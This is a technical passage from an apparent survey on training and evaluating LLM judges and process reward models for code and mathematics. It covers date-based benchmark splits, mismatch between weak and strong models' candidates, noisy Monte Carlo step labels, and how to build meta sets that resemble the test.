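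*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) provides the best evidence of a shift in LiveCodeBench beyond contamination. It uses the published scores of 28 models on 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 to predict each model's score in a given month from its earlier scores. With related models grouped, predictions from the previous month's score were off by 8.2 points on average, and predictions from the score twelve months earlier were off by 18.7 points.

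Contamination could cause some of this, because the older months include problems that the models may have memorised. To test this, Thomas and colleagues predicted each score either from the latest month or from the average of all earlier months. Using the latest month cut the error by 45% in the full data, and by 39% when they included only months after each model's cut-off. The problems must therefore have changed in a way that affects scores, although this analysis doesn't show whether they became harder or just different.

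### What a split by date guarantees

A split by date puts problems released before a chosen day in the training pool and later ones in the test set. This keeps test problems out of the training pool and matches real use, where a model learns from past problems and works on future ones. Difficulty and topics can still change between the two sets, and either change could contribute to a lower test score. The split also can't rule out that the base model saw test problems before this round of training.

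In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 24,269 problems to make it write more varied sets of answers. These included 599 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to July 2024. The 279 test problems appeared later, between August 2024 and February 2025. The researchers say that this split by date excludes overlap with the fine-tuning data but not with the base model's pretraining data.

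The risk of contamination here looks limited. The base model came out in September 2024, so its pretraining data could contain only the earliest test problems. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also compare two training methods that start from the same base model, and any contamination would probably raise both scores. Contamination matters more for absolute scores and for comparisons between different base models. The same caveat applies to Qin and colleagues, who also split LiveCodeBench by date. A judge might recognise a familiar solution, and a policy model might reproduce one from memory.

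A longer test period contains more problems, but the older ones are more likely to be contaminated. *LeetCodeDataset* (2025) recommends testing on the last 6 to 12 months. LeetCode adds about 350 problems a year, so for a model that solves half of them, the standard error of its score would be about 3.8 percentage points with six months of problems and 2.7 with twelve.

### Why random splits hide the change

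A random split draws the training and validation problems from the same months. For nearly every validation problem, the training data then includes problems from the same contests, with similar topics, difficulty and style. It won't include such problems for future contests, so the validation score is usually too high.

In this invented example, two judges are trained on a year of contest problems, 100 from each month. Judge A is right on 90% of problems when its training data include others from the same month, and its accuracy drops four points for each month a problem falls after the training data ends. Judge B starts at 86% and drops only one point per month. The random split holds out 20 problems from every month. The date split trains on January to September and validates on October to December. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on problems from the next three months after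 training on the whole year.

| Invented judge | Random split | Date split | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| B | 86% | 84% | 84% |

The random split overstates the accuracy of both judges and leads to choosing the wrong one. The date split's estimates match the accuracy in actual use exactly, but only because the invented decline is perfectly steady. A sudden change in January would make its estimates wrong too.

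Real rankings can go wrong in a similar way when evaluators ignore dates. Thomas and colleagues ranked 19 models on assigning research papers to subject categories. For each of 11 target years, Llama 3.1 70B had the best average over all earlier years, but Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on was the best model in 10 of those target years.

In an early handwriting-recognition competition run by the US standards agency NIST, census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the test samples. Systems with under 1% error on held-out samples from the training source did substantially worse on the official test. When Yann LeCun later built the MNIST dataset, he included both groups of writers in both the training set and the test set. MNIST therefore allows a fair comparison of algorithms, but it doesn't measure how well a system trained on census workers' handwriting reads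 students' handwriting.

The direction of time also matters. Thomas and colleagues trained separate small language models on web text from single years. The models did best on text from nearby years, and their performance fell more on later text than on earlier text. A random split mixes both directions, even though a deployed model is only used on later text, which is harder.

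## How cheap candidates and cheap labels mislead a judge

The candidates in the JURIST training pool are also cheap to generate, since they come from two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The main test uses candidates from DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale. On the LiveCodeBench test problems, a random program passes 23.3% of the time if it comes from Qwen2.5-Coder, 36.9% if it comes from Qwen3-Coder, and 76.0% if it comes from DeepSeek. This trajectory mismatch would remain even if the training and test problems were identical.

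A weak model's wrong program often has a visible flaw, such as an undefined variable or an ignored constraint. A strong model's wrong program is more likely to look complete and orderly, and to fail only on a rare input. A judge trained on weak models' programs can get high rewards just by spotting visible flaws, but that skill doesn't help when both candidates look clean.

Weak models also provide few useful pairs on hard problems, because the judge learns which program is better only from pairs in which one passes and the other fails. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote eight programs for each of the 61 hard test problems. About 12 of those programs (2.5%) pass, so at most 12 problems could supply such a pair. The older training problems are probably easier for this model, but most of its useful pairs will still come from the easier ones among them.

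### Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 language models, GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, both to write answers and to check them. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. From each model's 64 answers to a problem, the researchers took eight, four right and four wrong where possible. Every model then checked these one at a time without the reference answer, writing out its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each one.

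A checker's true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its true-negative rate is the share of wrong answers it rejects. When stronger models wrote the answers, the true-positive rate, already mostly above 0.7, rose a little, while the true-negative rate fell sharply. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B.

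A drop of that size removes most of the benefit of checking. In Iyengar's notation, a checker accepts right answers at rate $\tau$ and wrong ones at rate $f$, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by $\tau/f$. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.95 and 70% of the answers are right before checking. If $f$ is 0.32, the odds triple and 87% of the accepted answers are right, but if $f$ is 0.83, only 73% are.

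Because strong models might make their mistakes on harder problems, Zhou and colleagues compared true-negative rates only on problems where every writer had produced at least one wrong answer. In their data, difficulty had no consistent effect on the true-negative rate. It mainly lowered the true-positive rate, because checkers often solved a hard problem wrongly and then rejected a correct answer that disagreed with theirs.

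To find out why the mistakes were harder to catch, Zhou and colleagues had a separate language model look for surface errors, such as self-contradictions, in the wrong answers. These errors became rarer as the models writing the answers got stronger. In their case studies, strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

When strong models wrote the answers, replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o, a better checker, improved the results only slightly, because both accepted most of the wrong answers.

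Some of the drop from 68% to 17% may occur because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B are related models. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that checking helps less when the two models' solutions are more alike, and that a checker from another model family often does better. But the true-negative rate fell for nearly all checkers in all three subject areas, so similarity between models can't explain the whole drop.

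### Judges trained on weak models' answers

The checkers in those experiments had no special training on weak models' answers. Strong models' mistakes are hard for any judge to catch, and a judge trained on weak models' answers could be even worse at catching them.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested this by drawing all questions from the same source and changing only which models wrote the answers. On DeepScaleR, a set of 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, the four weak models answered 17% to 26% of the questions correctly and the five strong ones 42% to 50%. Each training example paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model, so a judge could not succeed by recognising the better model.

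The researchers trained three judges with 8 to 24 billion parameters, using three training methods, on pairs from either the weak or the strong group. They then tested the judges on new questions with answers from both groups. Write $\text{Acc}_e(J_t)$ for the accuracy on answers from group $e$ of a judge trained on group $t$. Two differences matter here:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{weak}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

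$$\text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{strong}}) - \text{Acc}_{\text{strong}}(J_{\text{weak}})$$

The first difference was negative for every judge and method on DeepScaleR, so judges trained on weak models' answers did worse on strong models' answers. This could be because strong models' answers are harder to judge. The second difference controls for difficulty by comparing both judges on the same answers, and it was consistently positive. Training on the wrong group therefore makes a judge less accurate, apart from any effect of difficulty.

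Judges trained on strong models' answers coped better with the opposite change, from strong models' answers to weak ones'. They judged weak models' answers about as well as judges trained on those answers did, and sometimes better. But they still scored lower on weak models' answers than on strong models' answers. If the only problem were that strong models' mistakes are harder to see, these judges should have scored higher on the weak models' answers. Unfamiliarity itself seems to make answers harder to judge, at least in mathematics.

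Despite the handicap, training on the weak models' candidates in the JURIST pool still improved the judge's choices among DeepSeek programs. To bring the training closer to the test, Qin and colleagues took the meta set's candidates from stronger policy models.

### Unfamiliar questions and unfamiliar steps

A process reward model can go wrong when a question is unfamiliar or when a familiar question is solved in an unfamiliar way. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems.

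For the questions, they converted the text of three mathematics datasets into numerical vectors and plotted them. The grade-school questions of GSM8K lay apart from the competition questions of MATH and OlympiadBench, which were closer to each other. For the steps, their evidence is a single example in which three models find the largest of five numbers from the sums of all pairs. GPT-4o analysed the sums, Qwen-72B set up equations, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters briefly tried out numbers and got the answer wrong. The example illustrates such differences but doesn't measure how much they hurt a reward model.

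Their remedy, RetrievalPRM, gives the reward model similar examples to read before it scores a step:

1. It finds the questions most similar to the new one in a collection of solved problems and adds them to the prompt, with their solutions and a mark for each step.
2. It searches the solutions of a somewhat larger set of similar questions for steps that resemble the step it has to score, and adds these too.
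3. It scores the step, with an instruction to ignore the examples if they don't help.

Restricting the step search to similar questions avoids false matches. The letter $p$ may stand for a prime number in one problem and for a probability in another, so two steps can look alike but mean different things.

Zhu and colleagues tested the model on ProcessBench, which contains 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if there is one. The score, F1, combines the accuracy $a$ on solutions with an error and the accuracy $b$ on correct solutions as $2ab/(a+b)$. A model that accepts every step scores zero, because it never finds an error. The table gives F1 with and without each kind of example:

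| Examples in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Steps only | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Questions only | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

The gain from using both was smallest on MATH, at 3.6 points, as expected if the examples mainly help with unfamiliar questions, since the model's training problems come from MATH. The evidence about unfamiliar steps is weaker. The similar questions come with solutions, so the "questions only" version also supplies steps, and adding the separate step search raised the average by only 0.8 points. Zhu and colleagues also did not compare steps that different models wrote for the same questions, a comparison that would isolate the trajectory mismatch.

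### A reward model that did worse than random choice

Qin and colleagues tested Skywork-o1 PRM, a public process reward model with 7 billion parameters that scores steps in both code and mathematics. They had it select from the candidates of four policy models on the same 131 LiveCodeBench problems. The table gives the share of problems on which the chosen program passes:

| Policy model | Random, all problems | Skywork, all problems | Random, hard problems | Skywork, hard problems |
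|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 23.3% | 25.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 36.9% | 36.6% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| o4-mini (high) | 75.8% | 74.1% | 61.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 76.0% | 68.7% | 54.9% | 42.6% |

With DeepSeek candidates, Skywork did 7.3 points worse than random choice, and 12.3 points worse on hard problems. On the 31 problems with both passing and failing DeepSeek candidates, random choice finds a passing program 16 or 17 times, while Skywork's overall result implies it found only 7. The chance of random choice doing that badly is less than one in a thousand, so Skywork's scores for the programs must depend on something more common in the failing ones.

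This result fits trajectory mismatch. The problems are the same in every row, but Skywork did slightly better than chance with candidates from the weakest policy model and much worse than chance with DeepSeek's. A reward model that relies on cues from weaker models' answers could produce this pattern.

Public reward models also appear to react to superficial features. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five on 4,687 mathematical solutions, using changes that don't affect the correct labels. Each model's scores were sensitive to some of these changes. A Skywork model reacted most to changes in position, and two others to inflated step counts.

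But the comparison doesn't isolate trajectory mismatch, because changing the policy model also changes the problems where the selector's choice matters. All DeepSeek candidates pass on the easy problems, so a selector can gain or lose only on the medium and hard ones. With Qwen2.5-Coder, most problems with both passing and failing candidates are probably easier. In Zhu and colleagues' comparison on ProcessBench, the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model had an F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K but 22.9 on OlympiadBench, so difficulty alone could account for much of the decline.

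The strength of the policy model can't be the whole explanation either. Programs from o4-mini pass about as often as DeepSeek's, but Skywork lost only 1.7 points with them, or about two problems. DeepSeek's way of writing may matter more than its strength. A clean test would be to train two versions of the same reward model on the same problems, one with weak models' candidates and one with DeepSeek's.

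Reward models don't usually do worse than chance on these problems. Averaged over the four policy models, random choice scores 53.0%, Skywork-o1 PRM scores 51.2%, and a later Skywork reward model with only 1.7 billion parameters scores 56.9%.

### How Monte Carlo labels go wrong

JURIST needs labels only for whole programs, but a process reward model needs one for every step. In Monte Carlo labeling, a language model, called the completing model here, continues the answer from step $t$ with $k$ different endings. The step's label is the share of endings $r_i$ that reach the known correct answer $a^*$:

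$$\hat c_t = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[r_i = a^*]$$

Suppose the problem is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. A solution correctly states that 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481. It must then factor 481 into 13 × 37, which makes the answer 3 + 37 = 40. If a weak completing model does this in only two of eight endings, the earlier step gets a label of 2/8 even though it is correct.

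Suppose another solution claims that 481 is prime. A stronger completing model might correct the mistake in five of eight endings and arrive at 40. The false step then gets a label of 5/8, more than twice that of the correct step. Both labels measure how often the completing model reaches the right answer from the step, which is only loosely related to whether the step is right.

Many researchers turn the share into a yes-or-no label and count a step as correct if at least one ending succeeds. In the example, both steps would count as correct. Sampling more endings under this rule mislabels fewer correct steps but more wrong ones. If the completing model succeeds 10% of the time from a given step, all eight endings fail 43% of the time, so a correct step would be labelled wrong 43% of the time and a wrong step would be labelled correct 57% of the time. With 64 endings, at least one almost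 always succeeds, so both steps would almost always be labelled correct.

### Measuring and reducing the noise

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo labels from four completing models with the human marks in ProcessBench. They sampled eight endings per step and recorded whether the labels placed the first error too early or too late. They also had each model answer every question 16 times from the beginning. They call the share of correct answers the model's self-confidence, although it doesn't measure how sure the model is.

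Labels placed the error too early mostly on questions the completing model rarely solved, where it failed even after correct steps. Labels from a capable Qwen model placed the error too late mostly on questions the model usually solved, because it could repair the mistake. Late labels from a Llama model were spread more evenly. Overall, labels were most reliable on questions the completing model usually solved.

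The SCAN method therefore labels steps only for questions with high self-confidence. It also divides a step's label by the self-confidence $SC$, with a maximum of 1:

$$\min\left(\hat c_t / SC,\ 1\right)$$

If a model solves a question 25% of the time from the beginning, the adjustment raises a step's label from 2/8 to 1, since the step has not reduced the chance of success. But the adjustment can't distinguish a correct step from a wrong one that the model repaired, so it raises both labels. SCAN partly compensates by using these fractional labels only for the last two steps before the first step from which every ending fails. It counts earlier steps as correct.

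A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on 197,000 SCAN samples had an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench. Ding and colleagues describe this as a rise from 19.9, but that was the score of a model that was only prompted to find errors. A fairer starting point is 28.9, the score of the same base model trained on an earlier set of uncorrected Monte Carlo labels. Trained on human labels, the base model scored 56.5. When the reward models chose among eight answers to mathematics problems, the SCAN model reached 70.1% and the one trained on human labels reached 69.3%, compared with 68.7% for a plain majority vote.

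SCAN's advantage over human labels comes from the easier problems. Its F1 was higher than that of human labels on GSM8K (80.9 against 68.2) but lower on OlympiadBench (45.9 against 50.7). The method itself may contribute to this, because keeping only questions that the completing model often solves gives cleaner labels but also makes the training pool easier.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, had each of seven models complete solutions from each step and labelled a step correct if any completion succeeded. These labels agreed with human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps. Larger models were no better. Agreement was 63% for a general Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and 66% for a mathematical one with 1.5 billion. A stronger model fails less often after a correct step, but it also recovers from more wrong steps, which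 are then labelled correct.

Their first correction uses a language model to check whether each successful ending explicitly repairs the step in question. If it does, the ending counts as a failure for that step. In the 10101 example, this would lower the false step's label from 5/8 to 0/8, provided the checker catches all five repairs.

The second correction deals mainly with correct steps that have low labels. The researchers train a reward model on the labels, replace any label that differs from the model's score by more than a threshold, and train again. They do this three times, with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

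| Training labels | F1 on ProcessBench | Accuracy when choosing from eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected Monte Carlo labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing repaired endings | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After also revising labels in training | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The gain in finding errors is large, but the practical gain is smaller than it looks. A single answer from the policy model scored 72.7%, which was better than selecting among answers with the uncorrected reward model. Selecting with the fully corrected model scored only 0.1 points higher than a majority vote, which needs no reward model.

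The second correction also assumes that when the reward model and a label strongly disagree, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this by saying that little noise remains after the first correction, yet in their own measurements the labels still disagreed with people on about 31% of steps. The later rounds improved the results, but they would not remove a mistake that the reward model has learned consistently.

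### Why bad labels differ from unfamiliar inputs

In trajectory mismatch, each training label can be perfectly correct. The judge has simply practised on the wrong mix of candidates, and with enough suitable examples in the pool, importance weights could correct the mix. With Monte Carlo labels, the target itself is wrong. Under the usual training loss, the best possible prediction for a step $x$ is the average label that such a step receives:

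$$\mathbb{E}[\hat c \mid x] = q(x),$$

where $q(x)$ is the completing model's chance of reaching the right answer from that step. A reward model with unlimited data from exactly the right problems would still learn $q(x)$ and not whether the step is correct. Importance weights would leave $q(x)$ as it is.

The two faults tend to appear together because both get worse when a weak model works on hard problems. As a policy model, it rarely writes a passing program, and its failures look different from a strong model's. As a completing model, it often fails even when the steps so far are correct. If it has an 80% chance of finishing from a correct step on an easy problem, at least one of eight endings will almost certainly succeed. If the chance is 5% on a hard problem, all eight fail 66% of the time, so about two thirds of the correct steps count as wrong.

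JURIST avoids this kind of noise by using unit tests, but tests that miss rare inputs can still pass a wrong program. A strong model's subtle mistakes seem the most likely to go undetected. For process reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, data weights can reduce the influence of a badly labeled group but can't correct its labels. FunPRM instead corrects the labels themselves.

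## Building a meta set that resembles the test

Data weights move training toward whatever the meta set contains, so whether the weights help depends largely on the choice of meta data. Building the set is mostly careful sorting, but several of the steps change the mix of problems, so a set that starts out close to the test can end up further from it.

### The procedure

1. Describe the expected test: where the problems will come from, how hard they will be, and which policy models will write the candidates.
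2. Reserve the latest problems as the test set.
3. Take the meta problems from the period just before the test. If the problems have no dates, take the hardest ones outside the test set.
4. Generate candidates with policy models about as strong as those expected in use.
5. Run every candidate against the hidden tests and label it as passing or failing.
6. Keep the comparisons that have one passing and one failing candidate.
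7. Remove duplicates within the meta set, and between it and the other two sets.
8. Compare the composition of the finished set with the expected test, and resample if they differ.

The third step relies on recent problems being the best guide to the next ones, which Thomas and colleagues' results support for LiveCodeBench.

The description in the first step has to come from what the builder knows before the test, such as the latest contests or a log of real requests. If the builder copies the composition of the test set itself, the test influences the weights.

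### The LiveCodeBench split

Qin and colleagues put problems released before August 2024 in the training pool, problems from August 2024 to January 2025 in the meta set, and the 131 problems from February to April 2025 in the test set. The midpoint of the test period is about four and a half months after that of the meta period and about 15 months after that of the training period.

The size of the training pool is less clear, because two papers from the same group give the same count for different cutoff dates. Qin and colleagues write that 601 problems appeared before February 2025. Zhang and colleagues, who trained FunPRM on the same benchmark, count 601 problems before August 2024 and 454 after it.

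The benchmark's release notes, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, list 612 problems up to July 2024 and 880 up to January 2025, so 601 fits the August date and is far too low for the February one. The FunPRM counts also add up to 1,055, the size systems-analysis.ru gives for the latest release. Of the 454 later problems, 131 belong to the test period, which leaves 323 for the meta period.

| Set | Release period | Problems available | Policy models for the candidates |
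|---|---|---|---|
| Training pool | May 2023 to July 2024 | 601 | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
| Meta set | August 2024 to January 2025 | 323 | o4-mini (high), DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale |
| Test set | February to April 2025 | 131 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale in the main test, all four in others |

The first two counts are upper limits for JURIST. Qin and colleagues leave out the Codeforces problems because there are too few of them, and they don't say how many problems the finished meta set contains.

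Each of the four policy models in the tests also generated candidates for the training pool or the meta set. The main test's candidates come from one of the two models that generated the meta set's candidates, so the two sets of candidates are as similar as they can be. A developer can't arrange this for a policy model that doesn't exist yet, and the experiments don't measure how well the judge would perform on candidates from such a model.

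### Choosing candidates and comparisons

Qin and colleagues sampled four candidates per problem from each of the two strong models and eight from each of the two Qwen models. They used the same settings throughout, including a maximum length of 8,192 tokens. These settings also affect how closely the meta set resembles the test. If the length limit cuts a program off, the program fails for a reason any judge can detect, and a meta set full of such programs would reward the judge for detecting cutoffs.

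Labels from unit tests are sometimes wrong, and a wrong label probably does more harm in the meta set than in the training pool, because each meta sample has more influence. The meta set is also small enough for a developer to write extra tests for it, which would be a lot of work for the whole pool.

The sixth step keeps only pairs with one passing and one failing program. If $c$ of $N$ candidates pass, there are $c(N-c)$ such pairs. With four candidates, that is three pairs if one or three pass and four pairs if two pass. With eight candidates, it is seven pairs if one passes and 16 if four pass, so a problem that a weak model solves half the time can count more than twice as much as one it solves once. Capping the number of pairs per problem prevents this. Both programs in a pair should also come from the same policy model, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments.

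This filter raises the share of hard problems. Qin and colleagues' accuracies imply that about 24 of the roughly 31 test problems with both passing and failing DeepSeek candidates are hard, and the rest are medium. Hard problems make up 47% of the test set but about 77% of the problems where a judge can make a difference. To match the decisions the judge will face, a meta set of useful comparisons should contain mostly hard problems.

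The filter also discards more problems as policy models improve. DeepSeek's programs fail 24% of the time on the test problems, and about the same share of problems is mixed. The best model on Vals AI's now-archived LiveCodeBench leaderboard had reached 90.5% by September 2026. If the share of mixed problems fell in proportion to the failure rate, four candidates per problem from that model would leave only about 30 useful problems out of 323. Drawing more candidates would recover some of the discarded problems, but using harder problems would probably help more.

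### Removing duplicates

Even with a split by date, the test set can contain an old idea that a site has republished in slightly different words. Developers usually look for such cases by comparing texts. Cao and Xie (2025) used three filters to keep test questions out of the training pool for *DreamPRM-1.5*, a process reward model for questions with images. The first removed exact copies, the second removed questions that shared key passages with a test question, and the third removed questions whose text similarity to a test question reached 0.7.

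The third filter uses a standard Python tool that computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the total length of both texts. Two questions of 300 characters each reach 0.7 if 210 characters match. Cao and Xie describe this filter as removing "semantically similar cases", but it compares spelling and not meaning. A problem that asks for the same algorithm in a new story will pass all three filters. The reverse can happen too, since two contest problems with the same boilerplate about input and output may look alike but need different algorithms.

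Duplicates inside the meta set are less dangerous but still wasteful. LeetCode often publishes a problem in two versions that differ mainly in input size, and a strong policy model may write nearly the same program four times. Counting these near-duplicates separately overstates how many distinct examples the set contains.

### How far the JURIST meta set moves toward the test

Composition is easiest to compare by domain. Qin and colleagues divide LiveCodeBench into six domains, one for each combination of site (AtCoder or LeetCode) and three difficulty levels. They report the share of problems that are hard and the share that are hard AtCoder problems. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share that are hard LeetCode problems.

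Dividing a group's share of the meta set or test set by its share of the training pool gives an importance weight, which puts the shares on a common scale. For hard problems, the meta set gives a weight of 27.9/23.0 = 1.21, while matching the test set requires a weight of 46.6/23.0 = 2.03.

| Group | Training pool | Meta set | Test set | Weight implied by meta set | Weight implied by test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
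| All hard problems | 23.0% | 27.9% | 46.6% | 1.21 | 2.03 |
| AtCoder-hard | 9.3% | 21.3% | 34.4% | 2.29 | 3.70 |
| LeetCode-hard | 13.7% | 6.6% | 12.2% | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| Easy and medium | 77.0% | 72.1% | 53.4% | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The meta set covers about half the distance from the training pool to the test for AtCoder-hard problems (12.0 of 25.1 points), but only a fifth for hard problems as a whole (4.9 of 23.6 points). These ratios are a fair measure of how well the meta set represents the test, although JURIST's learned weights also depend on how much the judge can still learn from each group.

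Hard LeetCode problems are slightly less common in the test than in the training pool, so their weight should be a little below 1. In the meta set they are less than half as common as in the pool, which gives a weight of 0.48. That weight would give the judge too few of them to train on.

The period that Qin and colleagues chose does not cause the mismatch. Zhang and colleagues break down their results by difficulty for all 454 problems from August 2024 onward and for the 131 test problems. Subtracting the test problems from the total leaves 79 easy, 102 medium and 142 hard problems (44%) in the meta period. A meta set with that share of hard problems would imply a weight of 1.91 for them, close to the 2.03 that matches the test.

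The share of hard problems fell from 44% in the full list of problems to 27.9% in the finished meta set. Qin and colleagues don't explain the drop. Keeping only useful comparisons should have raised the share, because strong policy models rarely fail on easy problems.

The last step of the procedure is meant to catch this. A simple fix here would have been to keep all 142 hard problems from the period and draw 91 medium and 72 easy ones at random. The resulting set of 305 problems would have almost exactly the same difficulty mix as the test. The builder wouldn't have known that mix in advance, but could have estimated it from the contests of December 2024 and January 2025.

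### The BigCodeBench split

Qin and colleagues had no release dates for the BigCodeBench tasks, so they split them by difficulty. They set aside the 148 hard test tasks and ranked the remaining 992 by the pass rates of the same four policy models. The hardest 20%, about 198 tasks, went into the meta set and the other 794 into the training pool.

Part of the difficulty mismatch on this benchmark comes from how the tasks were split. Zhang and colleagues divided the same 1,140 tasks into 800 for training and 340 for testing, and the share of tasks from the hard subset is nearly the same in both parts, with 100 (12.5%) in training and 48 (14.1%) in testing. Qin and colleagues instead put every task from the hard subset in the test set and also removed the hardest remaining tasks from the training pool. This is a reasonable way to imitate a judge that has to work on harder tasks than it trained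 on, but it makes the pool easier than it needed to be, given the available data.

Ranking by pass rate has weaknesses that a split by date avoids:

- The hardest tasks often have no passing candidate at all. If a policy model passes 15% of the time on a task, four candidates include both a passing and a failing program only 48% of the time. At 5%, the figure is 19%.
- Tasks with faulty tests look hard because correct programs fail them, so the hardest fifth probably contains more than its share of such tasks. Running the benchmark's reference solutions would expose many of them.
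- Some tasks rank as hard through bad luck. A model that solves a task half the time fails all four attempts 6% of the time. Fresh candidates for the chosen tasks, generated after the ranking, would remove this bias.

A builder could avoid the first problem by choosing tasks that strong models solve only sometimes. Pass rates also measure only difficulty. Two equally hard sets of tasks may use quite different software libraries, and BigCodeBench tasks differ from one another in large part because they use different mixes of libraries. Qin and colleagues sort the tasks into seven domains, such as visualization, networking and cryptography, so a builder could also compare the sets by domain.

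### Meta sets that resemble the test in other ways

JURIST's idea of steering a reward model with a meta set comes from *DreamPRM* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), earlier work by the same group on questions that combine text and images. *DreamPRM* trained a process reward model on about 1,000 examples from each of 15 datasets, which covered science, chart, geometry and common-sense questions. Its meta set was about 1,000 examples from MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions from 30 subjects, with images ranging from maps to sheet music.

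Cao and colleagues chose MMMU as their meta set to simulate realistic and varied reasoning, although it was not one of their five test benchmarks. They were relying on its breadth and difficulty rather than a close match to the tests. That makes sense for a reward model with many uses, because a meta set that closely matched one benchmark might have served the other four badly. The drawback is that nobody can check such a set against a single expected test.

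They also found that a model always answers some questions correctly and never answers others correctly, so they favoured questions with varied outcomes when sampling completions for the step labels. The same logic applies to JURIST, which needs comparisons with a right and a wrong answer.

For DreamPRM-1.5, Cao and Xie moved the meta set much closer to the test. Their main test was the 900 validation questions of MMMU. They took the meta set from MMMU-Pro, a harder version of the same benchmark, and left out its validation questions to avoid overlap. The policy model GPT-5-mini wrote the candidate answers for both the meta set and the main test. It wrote four answers to each meta question, and the finished meta set has about 1,200 data points.

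Cao and Xie also kept roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers. This suits a model that scores one answer at a time, which could otherwise do well by rating every answer as right. But if 80% of a model's answers are right, as GPT-5-mini's are on the MMMU validation set, balancing keeps all of the wrong answers and only a quarter of the right ones, so questions the model often gets wrong make up much more of the set than they do in real use. Pairs avoid this trade-off because each one contains a right and a wrong answer.

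Cao and Xie used an even closer match while tuning their settings. They split the MMMU validation questions in half, using one half as the meta set and the other as the test. Random halves of one benchmark resemble each other about as closely as any two sets can, but the tuning used questions from the final test.

Zhang and colleagues built a different kind of meta set for FunPRM, to correct noisy Monte Carlo labels for unfinished programs. It consists of finished programs for the training problems, with reliable labels from unit tests. The problems are therefore no newer or harder than those in the training pool. The set resembles the test only in the quality of its labels, which is enough for correcting the noisy Monte Carlo labels.

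| Method | Meta set | What it shares with the test |
|---|---|---|
| JURIST on LiveCodeBench (Qin and colleagues) | Problems from the six months before the test | Websites, policy model, nearly the same period |
| JURIST on BigCodeBench (Qin and colleagues) | Hardest 20% of non-test tasks | Benchmark, high difficulty |
| DreamPRM (Cao and colleagues) | About 1,000 examples from MMMU | Demanding questions with images |
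| DreamPRM-1.5 (Cao and Xie) | About 1,200 data points from MMMU-Pro | Subjects, policy model |
| FunPRM (Zhang and colleagues) | Finished programs for the training problems | Reliable labels for whole programs |

### Testing the resemblance with a classifier

A table of domains shows only the differences someone thought to count. A more general check is to train a classifier to tell meta samples from problems and candidates collected in recent deployment. If it does no better than chance on held-out samples, the two sets are alike in every respect the classifier could detect. A developer can run this check before knowing which of the deployment programs are correct.

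With equal numbers from both sides, guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the classifier knows only which group each sample belongs to, the best accuracy it can reach is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_k \left| d_k - m_k \right|,$$

where $d_k$ and $m_k$ are the shares of group $k$ in the deployment data and the meta set.

As an illustration, JURIST's test set can stand in for deployment data. With the three groups AtCoder-hard, LeetCode-hard and everything else, the shares of the meta set and the test set differ by 13.1, 5.6 and 18.7 points, so the best accuracy in telling the two sets apart by group is 59.4%. For the training pool and the test set it is 62.6%, so by this measure the meta set is only slightly harder to tell from the test set than the training pool is. The meta set is closer to the training pool, with a best accuracy of 56.0%. But these groups leave out the candidates,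 in which the meta set resembles the test set much more closely.

The classifier's output also contains the correction. If $c(x)$ is its estimated probability that sample $x$ comes from deployment, and both sides have equally many samples, then

$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} \approx \frac{p_{\text{deployment}}(x)}{p_{\text{meta}}(x)}.$$

A classifier whose only input is whether a problem is hard would give hard problems a probability of 46.6/(46.6 + 27.9) = 0.63, which makes the ratio 1.67. Weighting hard meta problems by 1.67 and the others by 0.74 gives the meta set the same share of hard problems as the test. Multiplying 1.67 by the 1.21 that the meta set already implies gives 2.03, the weight from the table. JURIST weights all its meta samples equally, so it doesn't make this correction.

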